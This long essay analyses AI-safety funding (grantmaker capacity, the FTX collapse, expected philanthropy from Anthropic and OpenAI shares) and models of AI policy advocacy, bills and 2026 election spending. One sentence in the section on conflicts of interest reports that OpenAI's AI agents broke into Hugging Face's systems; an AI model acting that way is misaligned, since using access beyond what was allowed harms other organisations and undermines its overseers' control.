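The 2019 EA Forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* described an effective altruism movement with billions of dollars, many talented people who could not find jobs in it, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that wanted to use the money to hire them. Grantmakers might have judged these organisations too weak, or they might have lacked the time to judge them and funded established groups as the safer choice. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision several times and once wrote that it did not have the capacity to review the application properly.

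Grantmakers who replied gave a different account. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported efforts to build the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 per round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and that the rest needed more work because the team was inexperienced or the idea was vague. Another commenter thought the scarcest input was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers had to consult about ambitious proposals. If so, hiring more grantmakers would help less than it might seem.

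By 2021 the money had grown much faster than the number of people. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes and were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of it. It described a funding overhang, or committed money that donors cannot yet spend well. In its illustration, a $50 billion fund yields $1 billion a year indefinitely, but employing 30% of the movement's 7,500 people at $100,000 each costs only $225 million, which leaves an overhang of $775 million. 80,000 Hours pointed out that this money would not go to waste, because donors could still invest it or hire people from outside the movement.

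Benjamin Todd had helped to popularise the term, but argued the following year, in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, that it wrongly implies a correct amount of funding. He preferred to ask where funders should set the bar for cost-effectiveness, because returns diminish but never reach zero. In 2015, the least cost-effective charity that GiveWell recommended did about 10 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash. The figure was about 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. On this view, a funder with growing reserves should lower its bar, unless it expects to find better uses for the money later.

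More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 80,000 Hours had warned that the company's value could easily fall by 80%. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

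Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, and ranked nearly all the grants it had made for such work in the previous 18 months. About 40% of the money would have met its new, higher bar, according to Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, including that the grant did not take too long to investigate. Staff time therefore still limited what the foundation could fund, even after money had become scarcer.

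### The money expected from AI companies

Funding for AI safety is plentiful again. Muehlhauser, who manages one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, expected Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

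In March 2026, Hazell roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they had $1 billion a year to place, each would handle an average of about $17 million to $33 million a year. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

The fortunes made at AI companies could add far more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traced what the company, its employees and its founders have promised to give. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion, while Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put it at $220 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's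 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quoted Ransohoff's projection that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year if both companies list their shares.

| Money | Estimated size | What has to happen before AI safety groups receive it |
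|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Staff find and approve projects |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most limits on selling end by spring 2027, and donors choose this cause |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company sets a timetable and chooses this cause |
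| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Limits on selling end within a year, and the founders keep promises that do not bind them legally |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion to $220 billion | The foundation turns shares into grants and chooses this cause |
| New giving from AI wealth | $37 billion to $40 billion a year | Owners give as expected and share prices hold up |

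These amounts overlap and use different share prices, so they should not be added together. Only the first row is money that a funder is already spending on AI safety. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund, and Olson reports that much of its safety research will continue inside the company. Employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. They may also put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

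The amount available to give also depends on share prices. According to Canelakes, the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading and $144 billion at the close two trading days later. That drop of about $12 billion is roughly twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

Even a small part of this money would strain the present system. Suppose a tenth of what Anthropic's employees and founders have pledged, including the match, reaches AI safety over ten years. At a share price of $83, that is about $1.8 billion a year. The field would need 60 more grantmakers if each can place $30 million a year, which would at least double the number in Hazell's estimate, or 18 more if each can place $100 million.

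### Whether grantmakers are really the constraint

Several readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that money was going unspent for lack of staff. One of them sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires people for a month or two at a time to distribute millions of dollars. This reader named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well by Coefficient Giving's own standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary evaluators fund groups like these because they seem good and short of money. The reader argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

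Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want more of its budget to come from other funders, or its uses for more money may do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may only recently have become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving's staff cannot reassess every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reassessments, but they would not help an organisation that wants other funders or one that falls below the bar. How much of the gap comes from a lack of staff depends on how common each reason is, and Muehlhauser gave no figures. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant, which would help SFF's evaluators with little extra work.

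Muehlhauser also pointed out that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas he expected most of his team's new staff time to go into working out strategy and creating projects. This answers the comparison with SFF, but the case for hiring then depends on whether grantmakers are good at creating projects.

Another critic estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 worked full-time as grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to assess. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and argued that the relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. The critic was unconvinced because that number could include almost anyone.

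The ratio suggests that grantmakers should not spend all their time reviewing existing organisations, but it doesn't show how much more they could achieve by starting new ones. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that they received no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to fund, such as policy work in important but neglected countries. An extra person reviewing applications would have little to do in those areas. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post therefore wanted evidence that grantmakers succeed when they create projects, and thought that ordinary field-building might be a better use of the same people.

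In one promising case, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The size of the grant reflects the funder's confidence, but it will take time to see what the research achieves. A better test would compare projects that grantmakers started a few years ago with those that came to them as applications, including the ones that failed.

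The value of one new grantmaker is also easy to overstate. Muehlhauser wrote that, without an additional hire, the money that person would grant would usually sit in an account for another year. If a year's delay reduces the good that money does by 10%, someone who grants $30 million one year earlier adds the equivalent of $3 million in extra grants. If the delay reduces it by 30%, because dangerous AI systems may arrive soon, they add the equivalent of $9 million. Both amounts are far more than a salary but much less than $30 million. A grantmaker who creates a project that would otherwise never have existed may add more.

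### Ways to place more money

Coefficient Giving could hire people it now turns down. Muehlhauser extended the deadline for his hiring round because too few people had applied. The round drew more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email an applicant posted. He had explained that rounds often end with fewer hires than planned because too few candidates meet the hiring standard, and that managers have little time to supervise weaker ones. Critics asked why he did not hire the runners-up, or more managers. Several of his past hires came straight from university and directed a great deal of money within 18 months, so lack of experience is not always the obstacle.

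Whether to hire a runner-up now or wait for an excellent grantmaker depends on how much good is lost to delay. Suppose the excellent grantmaker finds grants that do 1 unit of good per dollar and the runner-up finds grants that do 0.7. If each year of delay reduces the good a dollar does by 10%, waiting is better as long as it takes less than about 3.4 years. If the reduction is 30%, the two options are equal when the wait is one year. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI could arrive within the next few years, which is a reason for it to lower its hiring bar. The main objection is that the runner-up's average of 0.7 may include a few grants that do serious harm, and a busy manager may not catch them.

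The same reasoning applies to the bar for projects. In 2019 the Open Philanthropy grantmaker suspected that lowering it would be bad for the world, but could not easily explain why. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations and made bigger grants, which helped it nearly triple its AI safety commitments in a year. This gives the critics some support, because it suggests that the organisation's vetting capacity depended partly on how much checking it required. Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals to concentrate on its priorities, and regards staff time as the main limit on its impact. Nobody yet knows whether the faster grants are as good as the slower ones.

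In regranting, a funder gives several people a budget each and lets them spend it on their own judgement. This suits small grants to people the regranter already knows. However, a commenter warned that legal and administrative costs depend much more on the number of grants than on their size. If processing a grant costs $5,000, that is 10% of a $50,000 grant but 0.1% of a $5 million one. Regranting can also reveal who has good judgement. Another commenter proposed starting many people with very small budgets and giving more to those who do well, although it may take years to learn whether a research grant succeeded.

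Funders could also share their evaluations. If four funders each spend 50 hours investigating the same organisation, a shared report could save up to 150 hours. After Karnofsky described the ranking of past grants, some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish it. People from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, which might have been ranked, were happy to have their results made public. Others feared that people would treat a grade for one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation. Sharing the grades privately with other funders would avoid much of this problem. The greater risk is that every funder relies on the same report and repeats its mistakes.

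### What it costs to have few funders

New donors can fill funding gaps that extra staff at Coefficient Giving cannot. Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it could typically direct outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Some of these are opportunities Good Ventures will not support, such as certain conservative policy groups. Others are organisations that need a wider range of donors. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders.

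Many grantees also limit the share of their budget they take from Good Ventures. If the limit is half, each dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept one more dollar from Good Ventures, which is crowding in with a φ of 1. If a dollar does 2 units of good at this organisation and 1 unit where Good Ventures would otherwise spend it, the outside dollar does 3 units in total, within the range Coefficient Giving gave.

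A donor should treat that range with caution, because Coefficient Giving advises outside donors and was trying to attract more of them, and because it made the estimate before its own spending rose sharply in 2026. A donor who uses separate judgement, rather than relying on the same overstretched staff for recommendations, can also find projects that those staff have missed. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had been slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some of it.

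If three funders assess every project independently and each overlooks 30% of good projects, only 2.7% of good projects get no money, compared with 30% under a single funder. But more bad projects also get funded. If each funder mistakenly supports 10% of bad projects, at least one of the three will support 27% of them. Having several funders is therefore most valuable where failed projects only waste money, and riskier where they can do damage, as they sometimes can in policy.

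When a few funders dominate a field, people also hesitate to criticise them. *EA is vetting-constrained* first appeared anonymously, to avoid jeopardising projects that the funders it discussed might support.

Money from AI companies' shares adds a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A fall in share prices could then cut the budgets of the people who investigate the companies, and those people may be reluctant to publish findings that would lower share prices. Pollard reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, moved their stake in Anthropic to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit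 from it personally. The value of the non-profit's stake still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Political advocates can expect less of the new money than researchers can. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, although it separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Its employees and founders can support other campaigns, including those for rules that Anthropic opposes, but such rules could lower the value of the shares they have yet to give away.

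## Thresholds and uneven returns in AI policy advocacy

Advocates for AI rules usually work towards a single event, such as a vote or a governor's signature. A campaign gets no law if it persuades 49% of legislators, but the whole law if it persuades 51%. To judge what one more advocate would achieve, a donor therefore needs to know both how many people already work on the campaign and how close it is to winning.

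### Laws that need a minimum amount of effort

Suppose a law would do B units of good, and it passes only if the total effort behind it, x, reaches a threshold T that nobody knows exactly. Then

expected good = B × (chance that T is no higher than x)

Another unit of effort makes a difference only if T lies just above x, so its value is the slope of this curve:

value of the next unit = B × f(x)

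Here f(x) is the probability density of T at x, roughly the chance that the threshold lies between x and x + 1.

If T is log-uniform between a and b, like the difficulty of a research problem in Cotton-Barratt's model, f(x) is 1/(x ln(b/a)) and returns are again logarithmic. But advocates sometimes know much more about T than this. The table shows how many percentage points the next unit adds to the chance of passage when the threshold is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000, and when it is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

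| Effort so far | T between 10 and 1,000 (log-uniform) | T near 100 (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 130 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

In the middle column, the smaller campaign is the better choice, as 1/W implies. In the right-hand column, a unit of effort achieves over 2,000 times as much at 90 as at 40. It also achieves more at 130 than at 40, even though the campaign at 130 has probably already won.

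The right column to use depends on how far the bill has progressed. Nobody can say how much work it will take to pass a type of law that no legislature has considered, so the log-uniform column is a fair starting point. Once a bill has a sponsor and advocates have asked most members how they will vote, the advocates may know that they are four votes short and which eight members are undecided. Comparing campaigns by headcount is therefore more reasonable before a bill exists than in the weeks before a vote.

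A coalition can also fund a larger increase than any single donor can. Sixty more units would take the campaign from 40 to 100 and raise its chance of success from almost nothing to 50%. Those units add an average of 0.8 percentage points each, although the first adds only 0.001.

### Campaigns with opponents

The threshold may move because somebody is working to raise it. Economists often model such struggles with a contest formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If supporters spend x and opponents spend y, then

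chance that supporters win = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly a difference in effort affects who wins. When r is close to zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances, however much effort each puts in. When r is very large, the side that puts in more effort almost always wins.

If x is much smaller than y, the chance is close to (x/y)^r. Doubling a small campaign therefore multiplies its chance by about 1.4 if r is 0.5, by two if r is 1 and by four if r is 2. Small campaigns have increasing returns only if r is greater than 1. In that case, returns increase until

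x = y × ((r − 1)/(r + 1))^(1/r)

This is 34% of the opponents' effort when r is 1.5, 58% when r is 2 and 79% when r is 3. With r at 2 and y at 100, the formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the earlier start-up costs example. The next table shows how many percentage points one more unit adds when opponents spend 100.

| Supporters' effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
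| 50 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When r is 1, the first unit of effort adds 1/y to the chance of winning. If one tiny campaign faces ten times as much opposition as another, joining it adds only a tenth as much to its chance of winning. Someone who compares the two policies only by their number of advocates will miss this difference.

Opponents may also respond by spending more. Suppose r is 1, supporters spend 20 and opponents spend 80, so supporters have a 20% chance. Another 10 units from supporters raises this to 27% if opponents do nothing and to 25% if they also add 10. If opponents add 40, the chance stays at 20%. Something like this may have happened in AI policy. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives who want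 light regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, called the network a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. This is an outsider's view, and the donors may have had other motives.

### Broi's argument about institutional change

The philosopher Antonin Broi argued in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that effective altruists might miss the best political opportunities because they assume diminishing returns. He defined a systemic intervention as one with increasing returns over some large range of resources. He reasoned that institutions are hard to disrupt, but that a critical mass of effort can move them to a better, stable state. People who take the easiest gains first will not find such opportunities.

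He illustrated this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who each choose between option A, a systemic intervention, and option B. If both choose A, they do 2 units of good in total. If both choose B, they do 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose B does 0.6 and the other achieves nothing. Option B has diminishing returns, since the first donor adds 0.6 and the second only 0.4. If each donor looks for the best use of the next dollar, both will choose B, although they would do twice as much good by both choosing A.

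Increasing returns give donors in any field a reason to coordinate. In AI policy advocacy, they also mean that donors may do better to save until they can afford a large campaign. Someone who expects diminishing returns doesn't have this reason to wait.

Broi added that small gains can make larger ones harder to win. If charities provide a service that the state has not, the people most likely to lobby the state may turn to the charities instead, which weakens the pressure for reform. In AI policy, a law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans could satisfy legislators who would otherwise have supported mandatory tests.

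He gave no confirmed example of a systemic intervention, and claimed only that effective altruists might overlook one if it existed. He also conceded that expected returns can diminish when the threshold is unknown, as in the log-uniform case in the first table. He doubted that well-funded election campaigns have increasing returns, because a donor to one should expect a small effect roughly proportional to the gift. His argument is strongest when people can estimate a policy's threshold and no existing group can reach it alone.

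### Partial wins and lasting coalitions

Legislators can also pass part of what advocates want. Suppose the full law does 100 units of good and needs about 100 units of effort, while a weaker version does 30 units of good and needs about 50 units of effort. The standard deviation of the effort needed is 15 for each. After 40 units of effort, the next unit adds 0.0009 units of expected good if only the full law counts. If the weaker version can pass by itself, the next unit adds 0.64, about 700 times as much. With many possible versions, each needing slightly more effort than the last, expected good rises fairly smoothly with effort.

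An advocate who cannot stop a bad bill or pass a good one may still win an amendment that changes a definition or shortens a reporting deadline. A group with two staff members can do this if a legislator trusts them, so a policy field may offer useful work even when it is far too small to get a new law passed.

Advocates who lose a vote keep some of what they built, such as a list of supporters or a good relationship with a committee's staff. Suppose a group adds 20 units of effort every session and keeps 80% of its accumulated effort from one session to the next. It has about 67 units in the fifth session and 89 in the tenth, and approaches 100 over time. If it keeps only half, it never gets past 40. Two groups with the same budget can therefore have very different prospects. A donor would learn more from asking how many staff and allies each group kept after its last defeat than from comparing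 their budgets.

These replies weaken Broi's argument where laws are divisible and coalitions last. They weaken it less for a policy that works only as a whole. For example, a cap on the computing power used to train AI models may achieve little if it covers half the companies, since the others can exceed it.

### What research on lobbying has found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the most thorough study of American lobbying, gives little support to the idea that the side with more money usually wins. It followed a random sample of 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the federal government between 1999 and 2002, each for about four years. It draws on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and covers 214 sides and 2,221 advocates. Earlier research had often concentrated on famous cases or on bills that reached a vote, which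 most issues never do.

According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was defending the existing policy. When advocates of change did succeed, policy tended to change a great deal.

If policy has thresholds, we would expect long periods without change followed by a large change. This pattern also suggests adding the status quo's advantage to the contest formula. If r is 1 and each unit of defensive effort counts as much as four units of effort for change, challengers who match their opponents' spending have a 20% chance of winning instead of 50%.

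The weak link between money and outcomes is harder to interpret. It could mean that r is small, so extra spending achieves little on either side. But groups also spend more when they expect a hard fight, which would hide some of money's effect. Existing policy also already reflects the influence of groups that were powerful in the past. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, the book also found that money gets groups into Washington policy debates, even though it doesn't bring victory. The concerns of poor people, who have few lobbyists, hardly appeared on the congressional agenda.

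For a new field, this suggests high returns on the first few advocates, who get an issue noticed, and lower returns on the money that follows. People inside government may be more valuable than either. About 40% of the advocates in the study were officials. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that only four issues were reframed, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), which gives advocates reason to have modest expectations about changing how people see an issue. Most issues in the sample involved Congress, so these findings may not apply to regulators, courts or state legislatures.

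### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why policy change comes in bursts. He described three largely independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists develop, and political events such as elections. A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a crisis or a change of government. The window usually closes soon, so advocates who start writing a proposal once it opens are likely to be too late.

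A window temporarily lowers the threshold T. Suppose T is normally near 100 but falls to about 50 when a window opens, with the same standard deviation. A campaign with 40 units of effort then has a 25% chance of passing its law instead of almost none, and one with 60 units has a 75% chance. If a window opens in one year out of ten, one more unit of effort raises the 40-unit campaign's chance by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year, over 200 times as much as if no window ever opened. This assumes the campaign can keep its staff and contacts until a window opens.

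Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, since people often recognise a policy window by the law that came out of it. In September 2026, a window seemed to open for AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on electricity costs before the November elections. Concern about AI had risen, but advocates still had to compete for time on a crowded congressional calendar.

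### State laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how a campaign can clear one threshold and fail at the next. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill to make developers of the most advanced models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, concerned that it was too broad and would stifle innovation. Once the bill had reached Newsom, winning over another legislator would have helped its supporters almost not at all unless that could influence his decision, while its opponents needed to persuade only him.

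The campaign for SB 1047 may have done some good despite Newsom's veto, by helping a later bill pass. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on AI rules, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the audits and shutdown capability in SB 1047. Suppose SB 1047 would have done 100 units of good, SB 53 does 30, and the first campaign raised the second bill's chance of passing by 40 percentage points. The failed campaign would then have been worth 12 units. Nobody knows the true figures, since Newsom might have signed a disclosure law without the first campaign.

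New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course within one year. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The governor's power to veto led to an amended law rather than no law, as we would expect if the reply about partial wins is right.

It is too early to tell whether these laws have made stronger ones less likely, as Broi's argument about small gains would suggest. The three main bills before Congress at the end of 2026 all go further than SB 53, so the modest state laws did not end the demand for stricter rules. But that demand might have been greater without them.

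### The Senate vote on state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

The wide margin doesn't show how much effort was needed to reach the threshold for defeating the clause. Senators can see which side is going to win, and some who would have accepted a moratorium had little reason to vote for one that was going to fail. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had negotiated a compromise version, withdrew her support the day before the vote. If her decision ended the deal, persuading her may have mattered far more than persuading any of the last 40 senators to join the majority.

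Opponents of the moratorium were also defending existing policy, the position that did best in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the same coalition could pass a federal safety law. But it suggests that a small group of advocates may achieve more by blocking a bad proposal than by promoting a good one.

### Bills before Congress

By December 2026, advocates had much stronger federal proposals to support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

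| Bill | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies | Allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

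Of these bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as its biggest problem.

A federal bill has to pass several thresholds in turn. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto whatever passes. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance in the House, a 20% chance in the Senate if it gets that far, and a 30% chance of a signature after that. Its overall chance is 4.8%. The table shows the effect of raising each chance by five points.

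| Stage | Chance of passing it | Overall gain from five more points (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| House | 80% | 0.3 |
| Senate | 20% | 1.2 |
| President | 30% | 0.8 |

The same improvement is worth four times as much in the Senate as in the House. An advocate with good contacts among House Democrats may find it easy to gain another five points there, but should compare that with the harder work of finding Republican votes in the Senate. If all three chances are low, improving just one achieves very little, which is another reason for groups with different contacts to work on the same bill at the same time.

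*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November. That should help a Democratic bill most in the House. The president's position is harder to guess. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to model releases, but an administration may prefer to keep its power over releases informal.

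### What election spending achieved in 2026

Groups for and against AI regulation both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers and key individuals to political groups, though much of it had not been spent on a race by polling day. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules and $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter ones. By this measure, the pro-regulation side was more crowded.

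Backers of Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had spent nearly $28 million nationally by late June, including $19 million to help him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. In March, each side had shown the news site Transformer a poll suggesting that its own ads were working (*Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI agenda.

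The value of winning a seat depends on how differently the candidates would behave in it. If Bores and Lasher would vote the same way on AI, B was small, and neither side could have gained much legislation even by deciding the race. Bores might have been better at drafting bills and winning over colleagues, which is a reason to put B above zero. Kovacevich thought both networks were also showing other politicians what happens to those who lead on regulation. Leading the Future could not undo the RAISE Act by defeating its co-author, but it could make other legislators less willing to write similar bills.

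Gage's account of the general election shows how little win rates reveal.

| Network | Position | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, with one federal law overriding the states' | Lost all three competitive races it chose, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for leading developers | Four Democrats won, and four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Against candidates close to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
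| Guardrails Alliance | Against candidates close to the AI industry | All five targets lost |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the defeated targets were Republicans. Public First is the most useful comparison because its network supported candidates of both parties on the same issue. Its candidates' results followed party lines, which suggests the national swing toward Democrats mattered more than its money. One of Guardrails Alliance's targets, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat, so the swing cannot explain his defeat, but a single race is weak evidence.

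Groups can also raise their win rates by supporting candidates who need no help. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, reported winning 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future similarly spent most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

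Under the threshold model, extra spending in a safe seat does little to change who wins. Suppose $1 million moves the margin between two candidates by half a point, and the forecast of that margin has a standard deviation of five points. In a tied race, the money raises the candidate's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If the candidate is already 15 points ahead, it adds about 0.04 percentage points. Spending in safe seats may still buy gratitude or access, which a count of victories would not measure.

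Voters' concern about AI may have influenced the results more than either side's advertising did. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. More people chose other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many of them may care more about electricity bills than about the catastrophic risks that AI safety donors want to reduce, so they may not support the legislation those donors favour.

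### Moving money from research to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he argued that advocates should make up most of the AI governance field, rather than the quarter implied by his three-to-one estimate. He saw AI companies' bad incentives as the central problem. He thought people already understood those incentives fairly well, but that the field was short of the political effort needed to change them. His organisation was running out of money at the time, which gave him an interest in the conclusion but also first-hand knowledge of how few funders supported such work.

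His conclusion is stronger if the threshold is roughly known. Suppose a field has 75 researchers and 25 advocates, and passing a law takes about 60 advocates, with a standard deviation of 15. Moving five researchers into advocacy raises the chance of passage from 1% to 2.3%. Moving 50 raises it to 84%, about six times the gain per person moved. Even if the remaining 25 researchers could design a law only half as good, the larger move would still be worth making.

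The case is much closer if the number of advocates needed could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, with each doubling equally likely. Moving 50 people then raises the chance of passage from 13% to 29%. If the move also makes the law half as good, the expected gain almost disappears. Green-Lowe's argument therefore depends on how much existing research has settled, and on whether a realistic number of extra advocates could make it feasible to pass a law.

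Both have changed since Green-Lowe wrote. Advocates now have detailed federal bills to promote, so they need less general policy research and more people who can work out what a government evaluator should test and which standards a model must meet. Super PACs that favour regulation have spent tens of millions of dollars, but a television advertisement cannot replace someone who explains a clause to a senator's staff. A donor persuaded by Green-Lowe could start by asking each group which undecided legislators it can talk to, and what those legislators have said would change their minds.

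## Harm from entering a neglected policy area early

A failed campaign for an AI law uses up its supporters' time and money, and it may also make the next campaign harder. People who compare problems by neglectedness usually leave this out, because they treat all three factors in the formula as positive numbers. Neglectedness, 1/W, cannot be negative, but tractability is negative if the next person's work sets the problem back. 80,000 Hours' scale is logarithmic, so it has no score for negative tractability. A high 1/W then magnifies the harm. If tractability is equally negative in two fields, a newcomer does ten times as much harm in a field of ten people as in a field of 100.

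80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) warned that large, neglected problems are "precisely the problems where people can do the most damage". The article it announced, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, calls a field fragile if it has no settled reputation, if its workers can't tell whether they are succeeding, or if opponents can use one group's mistakes against everyone in it. It describes global health as fairly safe and says AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area 80,000 Hours recommends. A new field also has fewer people than an established one who can correct a newcomer's mistakes, and a legislator may have heard from nobody else on the subject.

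### How early work can do harm

A poor first advocate can set back a good idea. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. But after miscommunications and political conflicts in the hospital, his colleagues dismissed him as a crank and stopped washing their hands. According to 80,000 Hours, thousands of patients died before researchers proved him right.

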